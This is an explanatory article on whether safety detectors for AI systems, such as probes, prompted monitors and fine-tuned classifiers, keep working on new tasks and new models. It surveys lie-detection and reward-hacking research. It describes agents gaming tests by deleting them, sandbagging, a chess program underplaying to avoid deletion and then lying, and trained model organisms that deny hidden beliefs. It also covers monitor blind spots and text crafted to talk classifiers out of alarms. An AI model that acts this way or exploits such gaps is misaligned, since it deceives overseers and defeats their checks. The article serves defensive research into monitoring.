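# When a safety detector validated on one kind of task works on another

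## What does it mean for a safety detector to transfer?

A safety detector is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal computations and flags signs of misuse or misbehaviour. AI companies run detectors on chatbots, to catch people who want help with a cyberattack, and on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers test a detector on the few kinds of task for which they have labelled examples, then rely on it for other tasks too. A detector transfers to the extent that it performs as well on those other tasks as it did in the test.

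A coding agent that has to get its program past a set of automatic tests can repair the program, or it can cheat by deleting whichever test keeps failing. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for catching shortcuts like this, built from 173,561 labelled coding sessions, all from one language model, Qwen3-8B. Technology companies want AI agents to become the new way people shop, according to *Should you trust new AI agents with your money and data?* (Bisaha and Ruwitch, 2026), so a company might plausibly use a good monitor of this kind on an assistant that answers email and pays bills. That assistant has no tests to delete, but it might pay an invoice that nobody approved or forward a private message. The monitor's results on coding sessions don't establish whether it would detect either action.

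### What detectors read and what they cost

The cheapest kind of detector is the probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of the subject model (the model whose behaviour the detector judges). Activations are the lists of numbers that a language model computes, layer by layer, for each word fragment or "token" it processes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version. It takes the activation vector xⱼ at one layer for each of n tokens, multiplies it by a learned weight vector w, and averages:

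score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

A constant and a squashing function then turn the result into a number between 0 and 1. Because the subject model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. The Google DeepMind team estimates that its probes are over 10,000 times cheaper than a language model doing the same job. The main expense is the labelled examples needed for training, and the learned weights are specific to one model. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained new probes for every subject model when they evaluated lie detectors at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*

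A prompted monitor is a language model that receives a transcript and instructions and gives a verdict, without special training. It is common partly because it needs no training data of its own, but its designers still have to decide what to show it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but neither the agent's own prose nor the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot persuade the monitor with its explanations, and hostile text planted in a file never reaches it. Cooney and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice for one of their detectors. Their judge model received the whole transcript, including private reasoning, except the system prompt, which might have told the subject model to lie.

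Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a prompted monitor check every exchange could double the cost of running a system if the monitor is about as capable as the model it watches. To reduce this cost, Anthropic first asks the monitor for a one-token yes or no, then asks for written reasoning only about the actions this check flags. Many people now depend on this arrangement, because Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced it as the standard setting on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

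A fine-tuned detector is a language model with further training on labelled examples of the behaviour to be caught. It reads the same text as a prompted monitor and costs about as much to run at the same size, plus the data: Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, used 50,000 synthetic conversations about cyber harm and as many about chemical harm. The training can buy accuracy and resistance to attack. It can also stick too well. (Asked whether the user was French, one of their fine-tuned models went on saying yes to the harms it had seen in training.)

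Companies also chain detectors into cascades, where a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. One of Kramár and colleagues' cascades made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But if the probe is confidently wrong in a new setting, the case never reaches the language model.

### From scores to error rates

Every detector that raises alarms by degree produces a score. For a probe it is the number above; Martin and Roger take the probability that their model answers "1" and not "0"; Cooney and colleagues' judge gives a grade from 0 to 10. The alarm goes off above some threshold, and somebody has to choose it. A common method is to run the detector on harmless cases and find the score that only a tolerable fraction of them exceed. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write it as

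τ = Q₁₋α(scores of harmless cases)

where α is the budget for false alarms and Q₁₋α is the score below which a fraction 1 − α of the cases fall. With a budget of 5% and 200 harmless prompts, ten of the prompts end up above the threshold. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are so rare. With either method, the threshold comes out of a particular set of data.

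Suppose a team tries its monitor on 1,000 coding sessions and knows the truth about each.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cheated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Agent did honest work | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 cases, 100 of which are real misbehaviour. The base rate, or the share of all cases that are misbehaviour, is 10%. The detector raises an alarm on 80 of the 100 bad cases, so its detection rate, or true positive rate, is 80%. It also raises an alarm on 45 of the 900 harmless cases, so its false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is 5%. Of the 125 alarms, 80 are correct, so its precision is 64%.

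Plain accuracy would be 93.5%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would still score 90%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the detection rate with the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. That gives (80% + 95%) / 2 = 87.5% for this monitor and 50% for one that never raises an alarm.

AUROC, the figure that researchers quote most, does not appear in the table at all, because it depends on the scores and not on the alarms. Pair each of the 100 bad sessions with each of the 900 harmless ones and count how often the bad one scores higher. The share of those 90,000 pairs, with ties counting half, is the AUROC:

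AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random bad case and S⁻ that of a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with the error rates in the table has an AUROC of about 0.96. The measure covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator could afford, so Martin and Roger supplement it with a version that counts only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

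These numbers also depend on what counts as a case. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that false alarms matter to an operator per task, while researchers often count them per row of a dataset. If a harmless task gives the monitor n chances to raise an alarm, each with probability p and independent of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per action and ten actions, that is about 40%. So a monitor could have the same error rates per action on coding and email, yet interrupt a much larger share of email tasks because they have more steps.

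### The five parts of a transfer claim

To be checkable, a claim that a detector transfers must specify five things: the detector and its threshold, the metric, the source setting where it was tested, the target setting where it will be used, and the acceptable loss of performance. Suppose a monitor caught 80% of the cheating in coding sessions, at a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on harmless ones. The claim for the email assistant might be that, at the same threshold, the monitor will catch at least 70% of the assistant's unauthorised payments and messages.

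A detector's definition has to include its threshold and any stored reference examples as well as its design, because changing the threshold or the examples makes it a different detector. Some detectors score a case by comparing it with a bank of reference examples, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that redrawing the bank alone could change the detection rate for one family of attacks from 0% to 100%.

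Gao has proposed a more detailed form for probes that monitor agents, an "Operational Validity Contract" with eight fields. It specifies what the probe predicts, what information was available to a competing detector at the same moment, which cases count as the same, when the probe takes its reading, the unit to which an alarm applies, the competing detector it must outperform, the data used to set the threshold, and the costs. Applying a result after changing any field requires an explicit assumption that the result still holds. Because the contract covers a claim about one setting, a claim of transfer between two settings also needs a figure for the acceptable loss in performance.

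How well a detector must perform on a new task to count as transferring depends on what it is used for. Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of real cases in which the coding agent overstepped. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise switch off all approvals, but arguably a step back for someone who checks every command carefully. Cooney and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a "weak hope" that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several and a "strong hope" that they will support statements about a model's beliefs with at least 95% confidence. A detector whose balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.75 could still meet the weak hope, but not the strong one.

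### Three strengths of claim

People who say a detector transfers may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that the ranking carries over, so bad cases in the new setting still tend to score above harmless ones. This is enough for a team that reads the 50 most suspicious transcripts each day. A stronger claim is that the error rates carry over at the old threshold, which a company assumes when it turns on an existing monitor without changing its settings. The strongest is that the share of alarms that are correct carries over as well. A company needs this if an alarm automatically blocks a payment, or if it has hired just enough reviewers for the alarms it expects.

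A detector can rank cases as well on a new task as on the old one and still raise far more false alarms. Suppose the email assistant produces 1,000 cases, 100 of them bad, as in the table, and the only difference is that every score is higher by the same amount, perhaps because the monitor responds a little to ordinary prose. The order of the cases doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.96. But the threshold also stays the same, so more cases exceed it. With the bell curves from before, a shift big enough to raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 30% raises the detection rate from 80% to about 97%. The monitor now raises 97 true alarms and 270 false ones, so only 26% of its alarms are right, down from 64%.

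A shift downwards is nastier. If every score dropped by that same amount, the monitor would catch only 39 of the 100 bad cases and raise about three false alarms. More than nine alarms in ten would be right! Someone who looked only at the alarms would conclude that the monitor had improved, while six bad cases in ten went past it. (The share of right alarms also depends on the base rate, and falls wherever bad cases are rarer, even if both error rates hold.)

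Real detectors can rank cases well even when their thresholds fail. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a probe that ranked cases almost as well when moved between 20 domains, but a threshold set for 5% false alarms produced false alarm rates of 26–31% or more in the worst twentieth of the moves. Gao reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 bad cases at its fixed threshold.

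Success at the old threshold also doesn't guarantee that the detector still ranks unsafe cases above safe ones. AUROC, which measures that ranking, averages over thresholds that nobody uses, so it can fall while detection at the threshold in use improves. Gao produced an example by retraining a detector to do well at low false-alarm rates. One of these claims is stronger than another if an operator can do more with it.

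### What changes, and why developers cannot simply test again

Up to three large things change between the coding agent and the email assistant. The first is the task family, meaning the domain, the environment and the way of misbehaving. Deleting a test and paying an unapproved invoice are both misconduct, but they share little vocabulary. The second is the subject model, if the assistant runs on a different model from the one tested. A prompted monitor can still read the new model's transcripts, but a probe may not fit its activations at all.

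The last is the action space, the kinds of output the subject model can produce, such as chat replies, shell commands or tool calls. Anthropic's rules for its monitor show how closely a detector can follow one action space. The published examples include force-pushing over a project's history, mass-deleting cloud storage and running production deploys, but none is a payment. Smaller differences between settings can matter too. Kramár and colleagues found that moving from short prompts to very long ones was enough to break existing probe designs.

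Repeating the test in a new setting requires labelled cases from that setting. Harmless cases are easy to collect, but harmful ones are scarce because real misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic tested its monitor on 10,000 real tool calls from its own staff but on only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping, since each such case requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice and label it. With so few cases, the monitor's 17% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%, even in the setting where the company had examples.

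Finding examples of rare misbehaviour can take a lot of work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one of the worst surprises for Williams, Sheahan and colleagues was "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the work). OpenAI's figures show that it occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-5.4. At that rate, someone who wanted 100 examples would have to search about 284,000 turns and would need a way to recognise the examples. Williams and colleagues used another language model as a grader, which is itself a detector.

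So researchers stage the misbehaviour. They instruct a model to lie, train a "model organism" (a model deliberately taught some known bad behaviour), or build environments where cheating is easy and honest work is hard. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the last approach across an unusually broad range of tasks, covering mathematical research, knowledge work, coding and visual tasks. Each family of staged cases takes effort to build, so most detectors are tested on only a few families, however many cases each one contains. HackTrace's 173,561 coding sessions, for example, are a huge sample of how Qwen3-8B writes code, but they cover only one of the kinds of work that people now hand to agents.

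## Does a detector trained on some kinds of misbehaviour catch others?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on lying. Researchers can get a language model to lie in many ways, and they can check what it answers when nothing pushes it to lie, so they can train a detector on some kinds of lie and test it on others. Detectors usually do much worse on the new kinds. Fewer experiments have covered other misbehaviour, such as cyberattacks and sabotage by coding agents, but one of them gave clearly better results.

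### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on more than one kind of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark holds 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, produced by four language models and versions of them. A reply counts as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false. The model's belief is taken to be whatever it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie.

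The benchmark sorts lies by what they are about and why the model tells them. A lie can be about the world or about the model itself, such as what it knows or has done. The prompt may encourage the lie, or the model may lie without the prompt asking it to. Five of the seven datasets use ordinary models, and the other two contain lies that researchers trained a model to tell. The counts below are for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

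| Dataset | What the model does | Subject of the lie | Reason for lying | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Persuades the user of something false about itself | Itself | Encouraged | 167 of 267 |
| Instructed deception | States false facts | The world | Encouraged | 3,045 of 5,432 |
| Insider trading | Hides that it traded on inside information | Itself | Encouraged | 423 of 1,080 |
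| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | The world | Inherent | 134 of 2,134 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | Itself | Inherent | 139 of 2,139 |

The benchmark's standard probe was trained on pairs of examples in which a model makes the same statement, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. Its balanced accuracy was near chance on most of the datasets at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests. On Llama, its AUROC was 1.00 for the convincing game, 0.41 for harm-pressure choice and 0.12 for the knowledge reports, where it rated an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie almost nine times in ten. A language model acting as judge did best overall, but it couldn't catch the knowledge-report lies either, because "I do not know" reads the same whether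 or not it is true.

The activations do contain information that separates these lies from honest answers. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on ordinary lies and tested them on another of the benchmark's models, Mistral Small 3.1. Their simplest probe scored 0.14 on the knowledge reports, but a probe trained on half of those reports scored 0.94 on the other half. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents plain fabrications and denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways, so a probe trained on fabrications ranks the denials backwards.

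That may be right for Mistral, but Al Zami and colleagues found that on Llama a probe's score depends a lot on which layer it reads. A probe trained by the benchmark's recipe scored 0.109 on the knowledge reports at an early layer and 0.936 at the middle layer. Even at the middle layer, it caught none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold. On Mistral, reading two thirds of the way through the model didn't help. A developer with no labelled lies of the new kind couldn't tell which case applied.

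Label noise may explain some of the failure, since Cooney and colleagues found it in the harm-pressure data, but it can't explain all of it. Al Zami and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of six datasets (the five in the table and the instruction pairs) and tested each probe on the other five. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own datasets and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers scored below chance. Leaving out the knowledge reports raised the average on other datasets only to 0.758.

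### Fine-tuning a model on its own lies

The probes may have failed in these cases because they learned from artificial examples, in which statements written by someone else were presented as the model's own. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), a study for Anthropic's research fellowship. They collected lies that models had produced themselves, then fine-tuned the same models to recognise them.

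They built 12 settings, most of which set one of a model's trained habits against another. In one, the model plays a family's press representative and denies a relative's criminal conviction. In another, a chess program learns that it will be deleted if its rating gets too high, so it plays a bad move and insists that the move was best. In a third, the model sees quiz examples in which the correct answer is starred, then a question in which a wrong answer is starred. It picks the starred answer and justifies it on unrelated grounds. Other settings test sycophancy, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user, and sandbagging, where it hides an ability. In total, they gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

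To label lies, the researchers first asked each question neutrally, to record what the model believed, and then asked it again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, they marked the case as a candidate lie. OpenAI's GPT-5, given the correct answers, then reviewed the candidates and removed the borderline ones.

This review changed about a quarter of the labels. Sycophancy caused much of the difficulty with labelling. A hint from the user can change a model's answer more or less at random, so a rule that counts every change towards the user's view as a lie will also count accidental changes. To check the review, one researcher labelled only about ten examples in each of seven categories. GPT-5 agreed with her on all of the sycophancy cases, 80% of the factual lies and 60% of the games. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

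For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained the model on half of the lie types, using equal numbers of lies and truths, and tested it on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training. On the others it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, only slightly above the same model's score when prompted without training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap between the two halves.

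Detectors transferred between some kinds of misbehaviour but not others. A detector trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. One trained on false denials of ability in a task with ASCII text (plain keyboard characters) transferred to the chess program that played badly on purpose. In both cases, the model claims to be less able than it is. Training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and detectors trained without examples of sandbagging almost never detected it. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

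Qwen3-235B, a larger open model from Alibaba, detected lies without any training for the task. It scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, while Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the lie and the prompt. Models of every size did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "did you lie?". These scores probably overstate the large model's ability a little. In the debate settings, the system prompt includes an instruction to lie, so the lies are easy to detect for any reader who sees the whole transcript. GPT-5 also made the final decision on the labels, and two large language models may agree about a transcript for reasons other than being right.

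### Why the lie detectors may have failed

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. When it follows the star and then explains its choice, the process that writes the explanation may never receive the information that the star mattered. If so, the model isn't hiding anything, and training it to confess means training it to report a fact it cannot access. The better results from third-person questions fit this explanation, because an outside reader doesn't need introspection. But this explanation does little to account for the failure on role-play, where the false statement is visible in the transcript.

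The other two explanations come from earlier work by Smith and colleagues. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. A model with low confidence may switch its answer because of how the user phrased the question, much as a stick insect misleads birds without planning to. The labels for self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if it appears to be its own, were especially unreliable, and 46% of them changed on review. The pressure may also change what the model believes. A model playing a press officer may internally represent the product recall as harmless while it is in that role. A detector trained on such cases would learn to spot a change of context.

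If the model can't inspect its own reasons, developers can have a different model do the judging. But if many of the labelled lies are reflexes or sincere statements, the category "lie" groups together things that have little in common inside the model, and more data of the same sort won't produce a general detector. Hopkins and colleagues did not look at the model's internals, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They also trained only a small set of added weights, for at most five epochs, and did not test on reward hacking or on deception from real use.

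### A better result from neighbouring harms

Martin and Roger used almost the same training method, and Roger worked on both studies. They too fine-tuned a language model to give a one-token answer, this time to questions about harm. Their main test used transcripts of coding agents that either did the assigned task or did it along with something nobody had asked for, such as a change to a security setting. They trained models on one dataset at a time, then measured how much of the possible improvement each had gained on these transcripts:

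share recovered = (A_other − A_untrained) / (A_direct − A_untrained)

Training the model only on conversations in which users ask for help with cyberattacks raised its AUROC by 75% as much as training it directly on agent transcripts did. For example, if direct training had raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.92, the cyberattack conversations alone would have raised it to 0.89. The directly trained model also had to generalise, because the team trained it on two agent environments and tested it on two others.

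The lie detectors look poor by the same measure. Suppose the untrained Gemma model also scored 0.60 on the unfamiliar lies and direct training would have raised that to 0.95. A final score of 0.70 to 0.75 would then mean the detector achieved 29% to 43% of the gain from direct training. The true share must be lower, because the trained detector barely beat the prompted one.

Conversations about cyber harm also helped when the researchers already had some agent transcripts. They kept the number of transcripts fixed and added more conversations, each with its own question. Performance on agents was still rising even when the conversations outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1. This suggests that a developer with only a few hundred examples of the misbehaviour that matters could improve a detector by adding thousands of examples of something similar.

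Resistance to attack also carried over. The team added text to users' messages that was designed to persuade the classifier not to raise an alarm, then trained the classifier on these messages. This made it harder to fool with similar text in an agent's own messages, although the size of the effect depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

The same training caused two failures. In one, which Martin and Roger call "overflowing", a model trained to answer "is this a cyber attack?" also said yes to chemical harm and misinformation, because it had learned a broader rule than the question stated. In the other, "sticking", the model ignores a new question and keeps answering the old one. This happened when it was asked whether the user was French. During training, each kind of transcript always came with the same question, so the model could get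 every answer right without reading the question.

Sticking happened when the new transcripts looked like the training data, but not on the agent transcripts, which look quite different from the cyber conversations. So resemblance to the training data helps a detector when the question stays the same but can hurt it when the question changes. A company that takes a classifier trained on coding sessions and gives it a new rule for the same sessions should check that the classifier follows the new rule.

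The remedy is to train the model on ordinary instructions as well, but the order matters. Each classification example contributes one token to the training signal, while an ordinary instruction contributes about 4,000, so the main run had 3,000 classification tokens and some 800 million others. When Martin and Roger shuffled the two kinds of example together, the classification training had much less effect. When they did all the classification training first, the model kept nearly all of its skill as a monitor and largely lost both bad habits. Multiplying the weight of the classification examples by 125 also worked.

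These results come mostly from one model family, Qwen3. The labels were also clearer than those for lies. A language model wrote the cyber conversations under instructions to avoid grey areas, and each agent transcript either contained the side task or didn't. The clearer labels may explain some of the contrast with the lie detectors.

### Training on fewer directions

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for a remedy in the model's activations. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) They trained a probe on role-playing lies from a small Llama model and tested it on three other datasets. The probe scored 0.874 when the model denied having traded on inside information, 0.706 when the model wrote a report that could hide the trade, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

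They then broke the training activations down into principal components. The first component is the direction in activation space along which the examples vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. A probe normally uses everything in the activations. Yoo and Skapars kept the top 100 components and asked whether a probe would transfer better if it could use only a few of them.

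To find out how much better a probe trained on the role-playing lies could do, the researchers deliberately used labelled examples from the target dataset, which a fair test of transfer would exclude. They added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved results on those examples, but they fitted the probe's weights only to the role-playing lies. With 8 to 15 components, the probe came close to matching one trained on the target itself. The role-playing data therefore contained directions that transfer, but training an ordinary probe had not isolated them. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations did.

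A developer in a new setting has no labelled examples for choosing components, so Yoo and Skapars tried a method that needs none. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the training examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and asked how the two groups differed and how useful that difference would be for spotting deception elsewhere. GPT-5-mini gave a high mark to a component that contrasted denial and deflection with giving details, and a low mark to one that mainly separated talk of illness and leave from talk of projects. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top mark twice.

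On the trading reports, the new probe scored 0.881, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe (0.706) and the deliberate cheat (0.929). On sandbagging, it scored 0.662, closing only 25% of the gap between 0.606 and 0.832. Scores on the trading denials had too little room to improve for the comparison to be informative. The judge also made mistakes, including one on the component about illness and leave, which the cheating search had picked for two of the three targets. The experiment used one small model and one training set of a few hundred examples. It is good evidence that the choice of directions matters, but weaker evidence for this way of choosing them.

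### What separates the successes from the failures

A change of topic seems to reduce a detector's accuracy only slightly. *Rift* (2026) describes probes that were each trained on lies about one subject: geography, science or history. Each probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly on the other two subjects, but all of the lies followed one template, and the probes may have learned the template. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes in different ways to see what affected their performance. The subject of the training facts explained 2.5% of the variation, while the wording of the instruction to be honest or to deceive explained 70.6%.

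How a model misbehaves therefore seems to matter more than the subject. This would also explain why Martin and Roger's chemical-harm conversations transferred less well to coding agents than their cyber ones, although both had the same format. Cyberattacks and sabotage by an agent both involve conduct such as getting into systems without permission and avoiding detection, while giving someone a nerve agent recipe involves none of this.

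Natarajan and colleagues recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception. The best single probe raised the average AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721, while the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. But they picked the specialised probes after seeing the results. On test sets they built for 16 named kinds of deception, the probe made for each kind beat the general one in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in only 8. Matching the probe to the kind of deception helps, but the categories people name are only a rough guide to which probe will work.

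Training on many kinds of lie at once is worth trying, but the evidence conflicts on whether it helps. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked on the other four but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on everything together did well on everything. This shows that a common direction exists, but the probe had been trained on every kind of lie in the test. Al Zami and colleagues ran a harder test, training on five datasets and testing on a sixth, and the average score rose from 0.732 to 0.850. However, Moustafa and colleagues never got their best result from a mixture, and Hopkins and colleagues found no benefit from more varied training data.

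A detector can also seem to transfer when it is only responding to surface resemblance. In the Liars' Bench knowledge reports, nearly all of the lies deny knowledge and most of the honest answers don't, so just checking whether a reply denies knowing the answer gives an AUROC of 0.916. One of Al Zami and colleagues' detectors scored 0.919 on this dataset, but it flagged 95% of the honest denials as well as 88% of the lies. When they compared only replies with exactly the same words (78 lies and 112 honest replies), the detector's AUROC fell to 0.712, which is within the range that random directions reach.

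The result also depends on how well the untrained model does. If it does poorly, training can improve its scores without teaching it anything about misbehaviour. Martin and Roger trained one model on a deliberately irrelevant task, telling good film reviews from bad ones. It became surprisingly good at spotting a model that was secretly doing mathematics while answering a biology question, partly because the untrained model's scores on that test were so badly calibrated. Without this comparison, a similar gain from training on cyber data could have been mistaken for transfer between harms.

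A strong model leaves little room for improvement, so the prompted monitor may then be the better choice for unfamiliar misbehaviour. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reached a similar view in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. All five of the probes it tested afterwards tended to rate lies as more truthful than honest statements on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Its best method without access to the model's internals used a small language model as a judge and averaged 0.926, while a version that also read the internals averaged 0.945.

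The judge did well partly because it could check facts against its own knowledge. EleutherAI's researchers built 120 conversations in which a model gave the same reply, that it didn't know the answer, both to trivia questions it could answer and to ones it couldn't. Three judges separated the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using whether they could answer a question as a guide to whether the other model could. This works for trivia because language models learn from much the same text, but it would not tell a judge whether the email assistant's last invoice had been approved.

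## Does a detector still work when the monitored model changes?

Companies update their models often, so a detector tested on one model may soon be used on another. A company can apply a text monitor, whether prompted or fine-tuned, to a new model immediately, but a probe's weights fit only the model it was trained on. Another model may have more layers or longer activation vectors, and even two models of the same size can represent the same thing along different directions. The company must either run labelled examples through the new model to learn new weights, or work out how the two models' activations correspond and keep the old weights.

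A text monitor's accuracy still varies from one model to the next. Cooney and colleagues told many models to lie and gave the transcripts to the same judge, with the same instructions and threshold. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.98 on Kimi K2.6 but 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, barely better than chance. This is probably because Kimi writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the judge can read there that it is going to lie. Llama gives only the answer, and the judge can't tell from a false answer alone whether the model lied or made a mistake.

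### Refitting the detector for each model

The judge was one of four detectors in the study, which covered 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The other three are small classifiers, which the researchers refitted for every model. The Apollo probe, named after the safety organisation Apollo Research, is trained on instruction pairs like those used for the standard Liars' Bench probe. The new Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations as it answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?" Some of its training examples come from models that lie and then deny it, so a "no" can come from a lying model as well as an honest one. The last classifier uses how strongly the model leans towards yes or no when asked each of 50 questions unrelated to the lie.

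To collect lies, the researchers chose trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked the questions again with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying through role-play, pressure or direct instruction. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a standard index of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that lies were always easier to detect in the more capable of two models.

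Despite that trend, results can differ widely between models. The Apollo probe scored 0.95 on both Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, but the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 on Qwen and only 0.68 on Gemma. A developer who picked the second probe because it worked on Qwen would find it much less accurate on Gemma, even after refitting it. Scores varied more in the lie-detection contest that EleutherAI entered. On one dataset, a standard probe supplied by the organisers had an AUROC of 0.950 on Qwen 3.5, 0.812 on Gemma 3 and 0.475 on Nemotron 3 Super, while a simple text judge stayed between 0.949 and 0.970. But that dataset was easy. On a harder one, the judge scored between 0.53 and 0.61 and the probe between 0.46 and 0.62.

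Refitting a probe also means setting a new threshold, and a small mistake in setting it can change the headline result. Apollo Research reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The published method scores each harmless reply by averaging over its tokens, then sets the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The code instead set the threshold so that 1% of all individual tokens in those replies exceed it. When the researchers set the threshold by reply, the detection rate on a set of role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%. Only the threshold had changed, so the original must have been too low and would have flagged more than 1% of harmless replies.

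### Lies that a model learned in training

Researchers can easily get examples of lying by telling a model to lie, but safety researchers worry more about models that learn to lie in training. They study this behavior by training model organisms, but it is hard to know whether an organism is lying at all. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing organisms, including some from Liars' Bench, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

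The team trained 13 model organisms of its own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some secretly assume the user is a woman, or a man. Others make deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, invent citations, promote themselves, flatter Anthropic researchers or steer users away from harming animals. For each organism, the team described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions and had GPT-5.5 tidy them up. The team then trained the model on these responses without the system prompt. The finished organism mentions its secret in its chain of thought but denies it in its answer.

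To check these beliefs, the team discarded every response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. It also gave the gender and maths organisms tasks that differed from their training and in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it. For example, translating "I was very pleased" into French requires a masculine or feminine adjective. The gender organisms built on the older Qwen version acted on their trained belief in 60% of these tasks, compared with 78% for those built on the newer version. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

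The three classifiers did much worse on the organisms than on prompted lies, even though the researchers had refitted them to each organism. The table gives balanced accuracy. Ranges cover two models or two versions of a prompt, and the other figures in the first two columns are medians.

| Detector | Varied prompted lies | Trained organisms | Gender secret, prompted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
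| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | 0.86–0.90 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still tended to rank lies above honest answers, so part of its failure came from a badly placed threshold, which a developer might be able to reset. The judge's 0.82 probably overstates its performance, because the judge reads the chain of thought and the researchers had kept only the lies that the chain of thought revealed.

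The last column helps to explain the failures. The researchers gave a Qwen model with no special training the same instructions that they had used to create the gender organisms, and it told the same lies. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still failed, so they can't detect this sort of lie whether or not a model learned it in training. The Did-You-Lie probe did well, so its poor result on the trained organisms probably comes from the training. That comparison covers only the gender lies, though. All 13 organisms also come from two closely related models that learned to imitate a prompt, and a model that learned to lie some other way might differ internally.

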